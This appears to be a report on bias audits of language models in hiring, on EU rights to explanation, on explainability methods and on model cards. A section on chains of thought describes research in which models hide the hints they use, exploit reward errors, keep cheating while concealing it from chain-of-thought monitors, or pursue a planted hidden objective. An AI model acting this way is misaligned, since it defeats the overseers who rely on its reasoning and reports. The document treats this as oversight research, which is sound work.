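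Anthis and colleagues want testing to continue, with tests designed for particular uses and tied to particular harms. They want developers to share information about how people actually use their models, and to work with outside researchers and the people affected. People can't write and grade enough of these tests by hand, so Anthis and colleagues also suggest having AI systems help, but warn that these systems may add their own biases.

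Some of this work has begun. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) offers a method for generating realistic questions that provoke biased answers, and a human-verified benchmark. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) had one model write 697 scenarios and another grade the answers. A person who graded a sample of 720 answers without seeing the model's grades agreed with the model on 98.8% of them. Automated grading therefore seems workable for simple judgments, such as which of two candidates an answer favours.

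### How many tests, and which ones

Suppose a model recommends 50% of one group and 45% of another. For an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

cases in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the tester wants to cover 20 tasks, 10 populations and 5 languages, there are 1,000 combinations, and comparing just two groups in each takes about 3.1 million cases. About 50 of the 1,000 comparisons would also appear to show discrimination by chance, even if the model treated everyone alike, unless the tester corrected for the number of comparisons.

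Testers can invent three million applicants to test a model for fairness, more than any employer could collect. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) collected more than 670,000 hiring decisions from 14 models for their comparison of Black and white candidates alone. Testers can also present the same application under two names, which removes the noise from differences in qualifications and reduces the number of cases they need.

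Choosing what to test is harder. A grid of 20 tasks leaves out every use its designers didn't think of. They could choose the most common uses, but only the developer and the companies that build on the model can see what those are. The most common uses also aren't always the most important. Far more people may ask a model for recipes than for help with an asylum claim, but a biased answer about asylum can do much more damage.

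### What hiring audits have found

Gao and colleagues modelled their audit on a field experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The companies called back applicants with distinctively white names 1.6 percentage points more often than applicants with distinctively Black names. To test language models instead of companies, Gao and colleagues created 24,024 pairs of candidates for real entry-level job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in name. The researchers showed each model one candidate at a time and asked it to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

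GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white candidates. Nine favoured Black candidates, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although two of these results are no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Of the 12 later models tested for gender bias, 10 favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either measure.

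A three-point gap in selection rates matters more when the employer is more selective. If a model advances 60% of one group and 57% of another, the impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) is 0.95. If it advances 6% and 3%, the ratio is 0.50.

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal of bias between generations of models, but only one of their models dates from 2023. They suggest that the bias reversed because developers later trained models to behave acceptably. This is plausible, though they didn't test it.

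Their prompt was also fairly bare, and more realistic prompts can produce larger gaps. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models simple hiring prompts that told them not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added details such as a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written explanations for their decisions never mentioned race or gender, so reading them didn't help to detect the bias.

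More recent models did better in a different experiment. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant after correction. Being listed first moved a candidate up by an average of 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect in the rankings. When Bhargava and colleagues made six models choose between two equally qualified candidates, all six also tended to pick whoever came first.

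Vohra and Ravikiran's results don't show that these models are free of bias. The audit could have missed small gaps, especially in lending and triage rankings, and it signalled race and gender only through names. In the more obvious tests, where four applications differed only in the applicants' names, the models ranked them equally every time and usually identified the request as a test of bias. They may not have ranked them equally because they recognised the test, since they also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore got their ranking results from applications of varying quality, which disguised the test.

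Recent audits differ on whether models favour women and minorities. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download. Job postings with "agentic" language, which stresses traits such as assertiveness, lowered the models' scores for women, and coded exclusionary language lowered scores for candidates who weren't white. The main cause of the lower scores was an explicit label stating the candidate's group, whereas Gao and colleagues and Vohra and Ravikiran used names. By contrast, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when assessing Japanese résumés, even when told to disregard name and gender.

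An employer can't use this literature to predict which candidates its own system will favor, because that varies with the model, the job posting, the instructions and how information about the candidate's identity reaches the model.

### Standard benchmarks and realistic use

Developers also test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. A popular one is the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ). In one of its questions, two people enter a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and one in a wheelchair, and the model must say who couldn't understand the discussion. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. Google and Anthropic have reported results on BBQ.

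In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) use the term "trick tests" for evaluations that ask questions few people would ask a chatbot outside a test. They examined whether these tests predict bias in ordinary writing. They had seven models write bedtime stories about children who grow up to do various jobs, descriptions of imaginary software users, and short texts for people learning English, then measured gender bias in three ways. "Neutrality" is the average distance from an even split between men and women in each job, "skew" is the average lean towards men across all jobs, and "stereotype" is the average lean towards whichever gender usually does the job.

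The choice of measure can reverse the result. Suppose a model makes every worker a man in 20 male-dominated jobs, such as carpenter, and a woman in 20 female-dominated jobs, such as nurse. Its skew is zero because the two halves cancel out, but its neutrality and stereotype scores are the worst possible.

The middle of the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 was the least biased on all three trick tests. The researchers then compared the sizes on each measure in each writing task, and the middle model was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons. Picking a model at random would have been right in three on average. Results also differed between the writing tasks, so a good result on bedtime stories would not have justified using a model to write language exercises.

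Lum and colleagues studied old models and only one type of bias, but later work also casts doubt on benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that bias benchmarks with similar designs rank models similarly, whichever group of people they concern. One fairness benchmark has models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as race, age and education. Its rankings correlated more strongly with those from knowledge tests than with those from other bias tests, and the correlation with knowledge tests was negative. Scores on such a benchmark may therefore depend more on how much a model knows than on how fair it is.

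### Treating groups alike or recognising differences

The audits above treat any difference between groups as a fault. That is sensible when two applicants have identical résumés, but a general-purpose model also answers questions whose correct answer depends on the group. For example, the American military draft applies only to men, and a synagogue may restrict its search for a director to Jewish candidates.

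Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them reward a model for ignoring group differences. They wrote 16,000 questions of their own. In half of these the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. They score a model on two measures:

difference awareness = A / N, and contextual awareness = A / (A + F).

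A is the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes between groups, N is the number on which it should, and F is the number on which it distinguishes when it shouldn't. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero for difference awareness. On a set with 1,000 questions where the model should distinguish and 1,000 where it shouldn't, a model that always distinguishes, and picks the right group whenever there is one, scores 1 for difference awareness but only 1,000/2,000 = 0.5 for contextual awareness.

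Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on existing fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. Telling models to avoid bias usually lowered their difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation might then say that neither sex was.

Some of these questions have factual answers, but others, such as whether employers should try harder to recruit from a particular group, depend on contested values. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against averaging the results into a single score.

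Bhargava and colleagues separate facts from values by asking models which of two candidates is likely to be chosen and which should be. In one example, the candidates for a technician's job differ only in race. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the employer would pick the white candidate, citing documented discrimination, but recommended the other candidate. GPT-5.5 treated the candidates as equal both times. Across all scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the candidates equally far more often when asked who should be chosen than when asked who was likely to be, while GPT-5.5 made little distinction between the two questions.

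A researcher studying discrimination needs the model to describe it accurately, while an applicant needs the model not to discriminate. Testing for only one of these can't establish whether a model does both.

### Who should test, once the use is fixed

Much of the case against a generally fair model applies less when the model has one specified use. A hospital might use one version of a model, with one set of instructions, to choose which applicants for nursing jobs to interview. The task, population and decision are then defined, so the hospital can calculate selection rates for the whole process, including any steps whose effects compound. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend this kind of testing.

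The result applies only to the system the hospital tested. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that passing an audit in one format does not certify a model for others, and the experiments of Karvonen and Marks suggest that a new company description could affect the result as much as a new format. A new model could too, so a yearly audit like the one New York requires may be out of date as soon as a supplier replaces the model.

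As the deployer, the hospital has to test outcomes because it has the real applicants and chooses the cut-off. But many deployers are too small to do this well. A firm that considers 100 applicants a year cannot realistically gather 1,560 in each group. It could pool its data with other firms, but New York's audits showed how pooling can hide disparities. It could also test its own system with invented applicants, if it has someone who knows how.

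Deployers may also be unable to fix what they find. Karvonen and Marks identified patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, and shifted them to a neutral midpoint as the models ran. This reduced every gap to less than 2.5 points, with little loss of general ability in most of the models. They applied the method to open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect and alter. A company that rents access to a closed model can change the model's instructions but has to ask the developer for any change to the model itself.

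Raman and colleagues' division of duties between provider and deployer implies that both have to test. A provider can test its model for foreseeable uses such as hiring, publish the prompts and formats it used, and warn deployers before it changes a version. It can't test the model with a deployer's own instructions or applicants, so the deployer still has to test too.

A supplier that builds hiring software on someone else's model often sits between the two. It may be better placed than either to run the tests, and it may also have to answer for the results. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Workday, which sells screening software to large employers, to face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling doesn't establish that the claims are true.

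Dividing the work this way still misses uses that nobody set up as a deployment. A manager who pastes five résumés into a chatbot and asks which candidates to call is using a language model to hire. Her employer may not know, and nobody records whom the model rejected. If developers published data on how people use their models, as Anthis and colleagues propose, regulators could at least find out how common such uses are.

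## Explanation requirements and what can be explained about large models

A bias audit compares groups, so it doesn't show why the software rejected a particular applicant. Explanation requirements are supposed to ensure that applicants can find out. The European Union has several, and in 2025 its highest court ruled on how much an explanation must contain. A lender with a conventional scoring model can meet these requirements fairly well. Large language models are harder to explain because their written reasons for an answer often leave out what influenced it.

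### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, deals with automated decisions mainly in Articles 15 and 22. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, give their view and ask for a human to intervene. Under Article 15, people can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

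Neither article mentions an explanation. The term appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which isn't binding on its own. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) therefore argued that companies owed people only a general description of how a system works. *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (Selbst and Powles, 2017) replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights. The question stayed open for years, and *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) still describes the right as implicit.

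The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrets protected the rest. But the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit.

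The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people in CK's position a "genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form she can understand. A mathematical formula doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a description of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the decision even if the system is complex. It may be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

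Companies could easily avoid the GDPR right if they only had to have an employee approve each score. The CJEU had already made this harder in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. As the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about* explains, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. The agency that calculates the score can therefore owe an explanation even though a bank or phone operator makes the final choice.

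Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends to decisions in which a human plays a larger part. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 86*, covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the "high-risk" systems on the act's list, which includes systems used in hiring and education. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

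This right applies only where no other EU law provides it, so a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it will have limited practical effect. For consumer loans, Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the Consumer Credit Directive replaces it. Article 18(8) of that directive entitles consumers to an explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks. Article 86 is likely to matter more to, for example, a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects partly because of a software score.

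Applicants probably can't rely on Article 86 until 2 December 2027, though the date isn't clear. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But legislators postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for most high-risk requirements. The right in Article 86 depends on this classification, so it can hardly work before the classification applies.

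People also need to know that a system was used on them before they can ask about it, and rejected applicants in New York seldom knew. According to Legal 500's *A Human In The Loop, Data Under Control* (2026), Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers of listed high-risk systems to tell people when they use such a system on them. BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, goes further in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons whenever they refuse to explain. It also wants explanations to contain enough for the person to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it.

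The European Commission has proposed weakening Article 22, which is now a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposes the proposal. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. Member states have since agreed on a negotiating position on the wider reform, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own.

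### Explaining a loan refusal

A global explanation describes how a model works overall, while a local explanation accounts for one result. A person who has lost a loan usually wants a local one. Suppose that a lender uses this formula, with income and debt in thousands of euros:

score = 300 + 5 × income − 8 × debt − 40 × missed payments.

The lender approves scores of 450 or more. An applicant earns €40,000, owes €6,000 and missed one payment last year, so her score is 300 + 200 − 48 − 40 = 412, and the lender refuses her.

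A counterfactual explanation tells her what change in her data would have reversed the decision. Write x for her data, f for the model and d for a measure of distance between two sets of data. The method searches for the x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 450.

The applicant is 38 points short. She would have qualified if she had earned €7,600 more or owed €4,750 less. She would also have qualified if she had missed no payments, which would have given her 452 points. Which of these is the smallest change depends on d, which reflects how many euros of debt the lender treats as equivalent to one missed payment. The lender could therefore choose the counterfactual that embarrasses it least.

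Some counterfactuals are more useful than others. Górski uses the term "actionable recourse" for explanations that tell people what they can do to change the result. For example, a rejected borrower may be able to repay debt or cancel some credit cards, but she can't become younger or undo a missed payment.

Feature attribution instead divides the score among the inputs by comparing the applicant with a baseline. Suppose the lender compares her with a typical approved customer who earns €50,000, owes €4,000 and has missed no payments. That customer scores 518, which is 106 points more than she does. Her lower income accounts for 50 of those points, the missed payment for 40 and her higher debt for 16. If the lender compares her with someone who earns €40,000, owes €3,000 and has missed no payments, the gap is 64 points and her income accounts for none of it, even though neither she nor the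 model has changed.

Attribution gets harder when inputs interact. Suppose the lender also deducts 60 points from anyone who has both a missed payment and more than €5,000 of debt. If an analyst starts from the second baseline and adds the missed payment first, nothing extra happens until the debt is added, and the debt seems responsible for all 60 points. In the opposite order, the missed payment does. A popular method called SHAP uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory, to average over every possible order. For feature i among a set N of n features, the value is

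φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every subset S of N that excludes i, and v(S) is the score when the features in S take the applicant's values and the others stay at the baseline. Here the method assigns 30 of the 60 points to each cause. But the applicant would recover all 60 by bringing her debt below the limit, so an attribution of 30 points doesn't tell her what repaying debt would achieve.

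Both methods are easy to apply to a three-term formula. For a neural network with thousands of inputs, analysts often use a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one. A program called LIME, for example, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, records how the network scores each one, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula is readable, but it only approximates the network's scores, and only for applicants similar to the one in question.

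Górski's more basic objection is that these techniques show how a system reached a result but not whether the result was justified. A bank might truthfully tell an applicant that her age, 55, contributed 40% towards its refusal without telling her whether it was allowed to consider her age. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, credit the computer scientist Ed Felten with a similar point. He distinguished algorithms that are secret or too complex to follow from those that people understand but consider unreasonable or unjust. More technical detail can help with secrecy and complexity, but not with injustice.

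Górski would therefore read the right to explanation as including a legal justification. That would give applicants reasoning they could challenge, but it can't replace an account of what the system did. A bank could write a lawful justification for a refusal that its model had based on age. The applicant needs the justification and some evidence that it matches the actual cause.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

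Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks explaining a black box is the wrong goal when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the model's decision for the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in.

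Rudin would instead use models that people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules. She argues that for tables of data with meaningful columns, simple methods often perform about as well as complex ones once the data have been properly prepared, although many engineers assume that simpler models are less accurate. One of her examples is a list of three rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and the number of previous offences, with accuracy similar to that of COMPAS. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well.

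Her argument is persuasive for credit scoring. Górski notes that lenders often favour simple algorithms because their staff find them easier to use. Interpretability doesn't make a model fair. Rudin's three rules predict that any man aged 18 to 20 will be rearrested, which many people would find objectionable. But a defendant's lawyer can read the rule and object to it, whereas COMPAS is proprietary and its critics had to infer its behaviour from its scores.

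Rudin's argument depends on an interpretable alternative existing, and for most of what language models do, none does. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can draft a contract or repair software. But the argument still applies to some uses of these models. A lender that uses a chatbot to assess loan applications when a scorecard would work as well can't defend that choice by pointing to performance.

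### A language model's stated reasons and its chain of thought

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. The model generates the explanation like any other text, and it may not describe the calculations behind the earlier answer. In hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, the models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender, even when changing either one changed the decision.

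*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the total, another worked out that the last digit must be 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This is a valid way to add, but the model had not used it.

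A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It may be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses that text when producing the answer. But information that the model never writes down can also influence the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, which indicated that the hint had influenced it, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned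 the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. For the message about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The model learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the settings its chain of thought mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Someone who read only the chains of thought would probably have missed this.

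These results come from models released in early 2025 and from a rather artificial task. Using a hint takes almost no thought, so a model has little need to write about it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that when a model can solve a harder problem only by working through it in writing, its text has to contain much of the real reasoning. In their tests, models needed considerable help to solve such problems while hiding what they were doing. A chain of thought is therefore more likely to reveal a complicated plan than a simple bias, which makes it more useful for overseeing agents than for explaining why a model preferred one résumé to another.

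Even this advantage depends on how developers train their models. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, used one model to read the chains of thought of another that was learning to write software. This monitor caught far more cheating than one that saw only the model's actions, because the plan to cheat was often explicit in the reasoning. When the researchers strongly penalised the model for reasoning that revealed such plans, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Developers who want readable evidence of misbehaviour therefore have to be careful about penalising models for what their reasoning reveals. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

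### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability research examines a model's internal calculations instead of the text it produces. Individual numbers inside a neural network rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise, so researchers look for patterns across many numbers, called features, that are active when the model processes a particular concept. They then alter a feature and check whether the output changes as expected. This is stronger evidence that the feature affects the output than finding that the two occur together.

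For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked their model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Texas were active as the model produced the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the output changed to Sacramento. The model had apparently identified the state first and then its capital, without writing down the intermediate step.

However, their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also relies on a more readable replacement for parts of the model, which doesn't behave exactly like the original. Rudin's objection to surrogates therefore applies here too, although experiments on the original model can catch some of the errors.

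*MIT Technology Review* named mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's internal mechanisms, one of its breakthrough technologies of 2026. By then, researchers had grown less confident that they could reverse-engineer a large model completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it was moving away from that goal towards narrower problems where it could measure progress.

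Regulators can use interpretability to investigate models, but not yet to certify them. Researchers can sometimes identify why a model produced a particular output, and sometimes correct the cause, as Karvonen and Marks did for bias. But nobody can yet inspect a frontier model's internals and establish that it contains nothing dangerous.

### Contesting decisions, finding defects and predicting behaviour

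Research on the psychology of explanation, reviewed by Mueller and colleagues, found that how good an explanation is depends on what someone wants to do with it. A rejected applicant wants to contest a decision, an engineer wants to find a defect, and a regulator deciding whether to allow a system on the market wants to predict what it will do. These purposes require different amounts of information, and advanced AI affects them differently.

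People can still contest a decision when a company uses a large model for a fixed task, because testing a counterfactual doesn't require access to the model's internals. Suppose an employer's model advances an application in 40 of 100 runs, and in 85 of 100 after someone fills in a two-year gap in the applicant's employment. The gap clearly mattered, whatever reasons the model gave. The applicant can then argue that she spent those years caring for a relative and that the employer shouldn't count them against her. The result is less stable than for a scorecard, since a different job description or order of candidates might change the figures. The employer also shouldn't send her the model's own account of its reasons as the explanation, because the CJEU requires the procedure and principles "actually applied", and even a fluent account is poor evidence of those.

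Many harms from frontier systems don't involve a decision of this kind. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers and copies people's records, those people have no decision to contest under Articles 15 and 86. To find out what happened, they would need an accident investigation.

Finding a defect is the purpose for which incomplete explanations work best. An auditor needs only one good lead, which she can then confirm by other means. If a chain of thought reveals a particular fault 25% of the time, and each case is independent, the chance that at least one of ten faulty cases will reveal it is

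1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

If the rate is 2%, the chance falls to about 18%. Real cases also aren't independent, because a model that conceals a fault once may conceal it every time. Finding no faults is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how well auditors can uncover a model's concealed goal. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, then had four teams investigate it without knowing this goal. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read the replies, did not. The experiment doesn't establish how much interpretability contributed, because it had just four teams and the successful ones used several methods. The researchers had also planted the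 goal, and a real one might be harder to recognise. But the result does support the view that auditors can make good use of partial explanations, provided they can see more than an ordinary user.

Explanation fails most clearly at predicting behaviour. Anyone with the lender's formula can calculate the lender's decision on any future applicant. A local explanation of one output from a frontier model doesn't allow such predictions, because the next user may ask for something entirely different. Chains of thought can show what an agent is about to do, but only while it is running and only if it writes down its plan. A regulator who wants to know in advance what a frontier system could do must therefore rely mainly on tests of its behaviour, and assume that it behaves the same way in use.

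Defenders of the explanation requirement can fairly say that it was never meant for that job. It gives individuals a way to challenge decisions about them, which they will still need when companies replace scorecards with language models. It doesn't give independent auditors access to a model's internals or unedited reasoning. Data protection authorities are better placed, since Article 58 of the GDPR lets them demand whatever information they need from the organisations that process personal data. But a company that rents a model can't hand over internals it doesn't have, so an investigator would have to get them from the developer.

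## Model documentation and public disclosure

Documentation describes a whole system, and people can read it before they use the system or it affects them, whereas a person affected by a decision usually has to request an explanation of it. FAccT researchers proposed two standard formats in 2018, the datasheet and the model card. Frontier developers have since expanded the model card into a report that can exceed 100 pages, but they often omit information listed in the original template.

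### Datasheets and model cards

People who train models often use data that someone else collected, and they may know little about where it came from. Timnit Gebru and others therefore proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. In it, the dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, which uses suit it, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Before training a model on old loan records, a lender could then learn that they came from a city with a history of redlining.

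A model card describes a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Margaret Mitchell and others, proposed the format so that people choosing between models could compare them on fairness as well as accuracy. A card was meant to be one or two pages long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). The template has nine sections, which *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists and *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) partly describes.

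| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version, release date, type of model, licence, who is responsible and how to contact them |
| Intended use | The uses the developer had in mind, and those it advises against |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance, such as age or lighting |
| Metrics | How the developer measured performance |
| Evaluation data | The data used to test the model |
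| Training data | The data used to train it |
| Quantitative analyses | Test results, separately for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, foreseeable risks and what the developer did about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and advice to users |

Separate results for each group matter because an average can hide poor performance on one of them. Suppose a smile detector correctly classifies 97% of 900 younger people and 77% of 100 older people. Its overall accuracy is (873 + 77)/1,000, or 95%. A buyer who saw only that figure wouldn't know that the detector misclassifies nearly one in four older people.

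The 2018 paper "Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards, one for a smile detector and one for a model that detects abusive comments. Each model performs one task, so its developer can state the intended use and then choose the groups, conditions and measures that matter for it. An employer who wants to use the smile detector to judge applicants' enthusiasm can see from the card that nobody tested it for that use. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list every use, so it can't choose the relevant tests for each one.

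Even a good model card may not reach the people a model affects. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that such documentation serves engineers and regulators better than it serves those affected. For example, a rejected job applicant's lawyer might read a table of error rates, but the applicant is unlikely to.

### From model cards to system cards

As models became more general, developers wrote more about dangers and safeguards. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) recommended that model cards cover risks and mitigations as well as intended uses and factors. Frontier developers went further and began publishing system cards, which report a model's tests, limits and safeguards. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, but left the model's size, training data and training hardware out of the accompanying technical report, citing competition and safety.

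Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 has more than 100 pages. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked what 13 companies had published about their flagship models, and its findings can help show how far such disclosures have moved from the 2018 template. The index counted anything a company had made public, so some of what it credited to Anthropic may be outside the card.

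Anthropic kept the template's sections on use and testing but changed their form. It published rules on which uses it permits, restricts and prohibits instead of stating an intended use, and it earned every available point for its usage policy. It also published test results on the model's capabilities and risks. It went beyond the template by naming outside organisations it contracts to evaluate risks, matching its safeguards to particular risks, and reporting how well the safeguards work.

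The largest omission was training data. Anthropic earned no points for disclosing the data's size, languages or subject matter, and only one of the four points for information about the model itself. OpenAI earned no points in either area for o3, then its flagship model. Wan and colleagues conclude that many companies' model cards and technical reports generally lack essential information about the model.

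It is harder to tell whether developers report separate results for each group, because none of the 100 criteria specifically covers them. Anthropic has used the BBQ benchmark, but this is a narrower test than measuring how well a model serves different groups in a particular use.

Test results are harder to interpret when a model's documentation omits its training data. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model saw 300 of them, with their answers, during training. If it gets all 300 right and 60% of the other 700, it scores 72%, although it answers only 60% of new questions correctly. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

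### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, introduced an index of how much companies disclose about their foundation models, also called general-purpose models. The researchers hoped it would encourage developers to share more and track whether they did. Each edition has 100 indicators, worth one point each. In 2025, 34 covered the resources used to build a model, 30 covered the model and its release, and 36 covered its use and effects. For example, a company earns a point if it discloses how much computing power it used in the final training run.

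Two researchers score each indicator independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 judgments and settled the rest by discussion. They then sent the scores to the companies, whose clarifications and new disclosures raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources |
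| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven company reports, and six that the researchers compiled |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggested that the index had helped to improve transparency. Much of that year's improvement came from information that companies first released in their reports to the researchers. This new information covered an average of 16.6 indicators per company.

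In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, neither disclosed anything about its training data, its model's risks or its safeguards.

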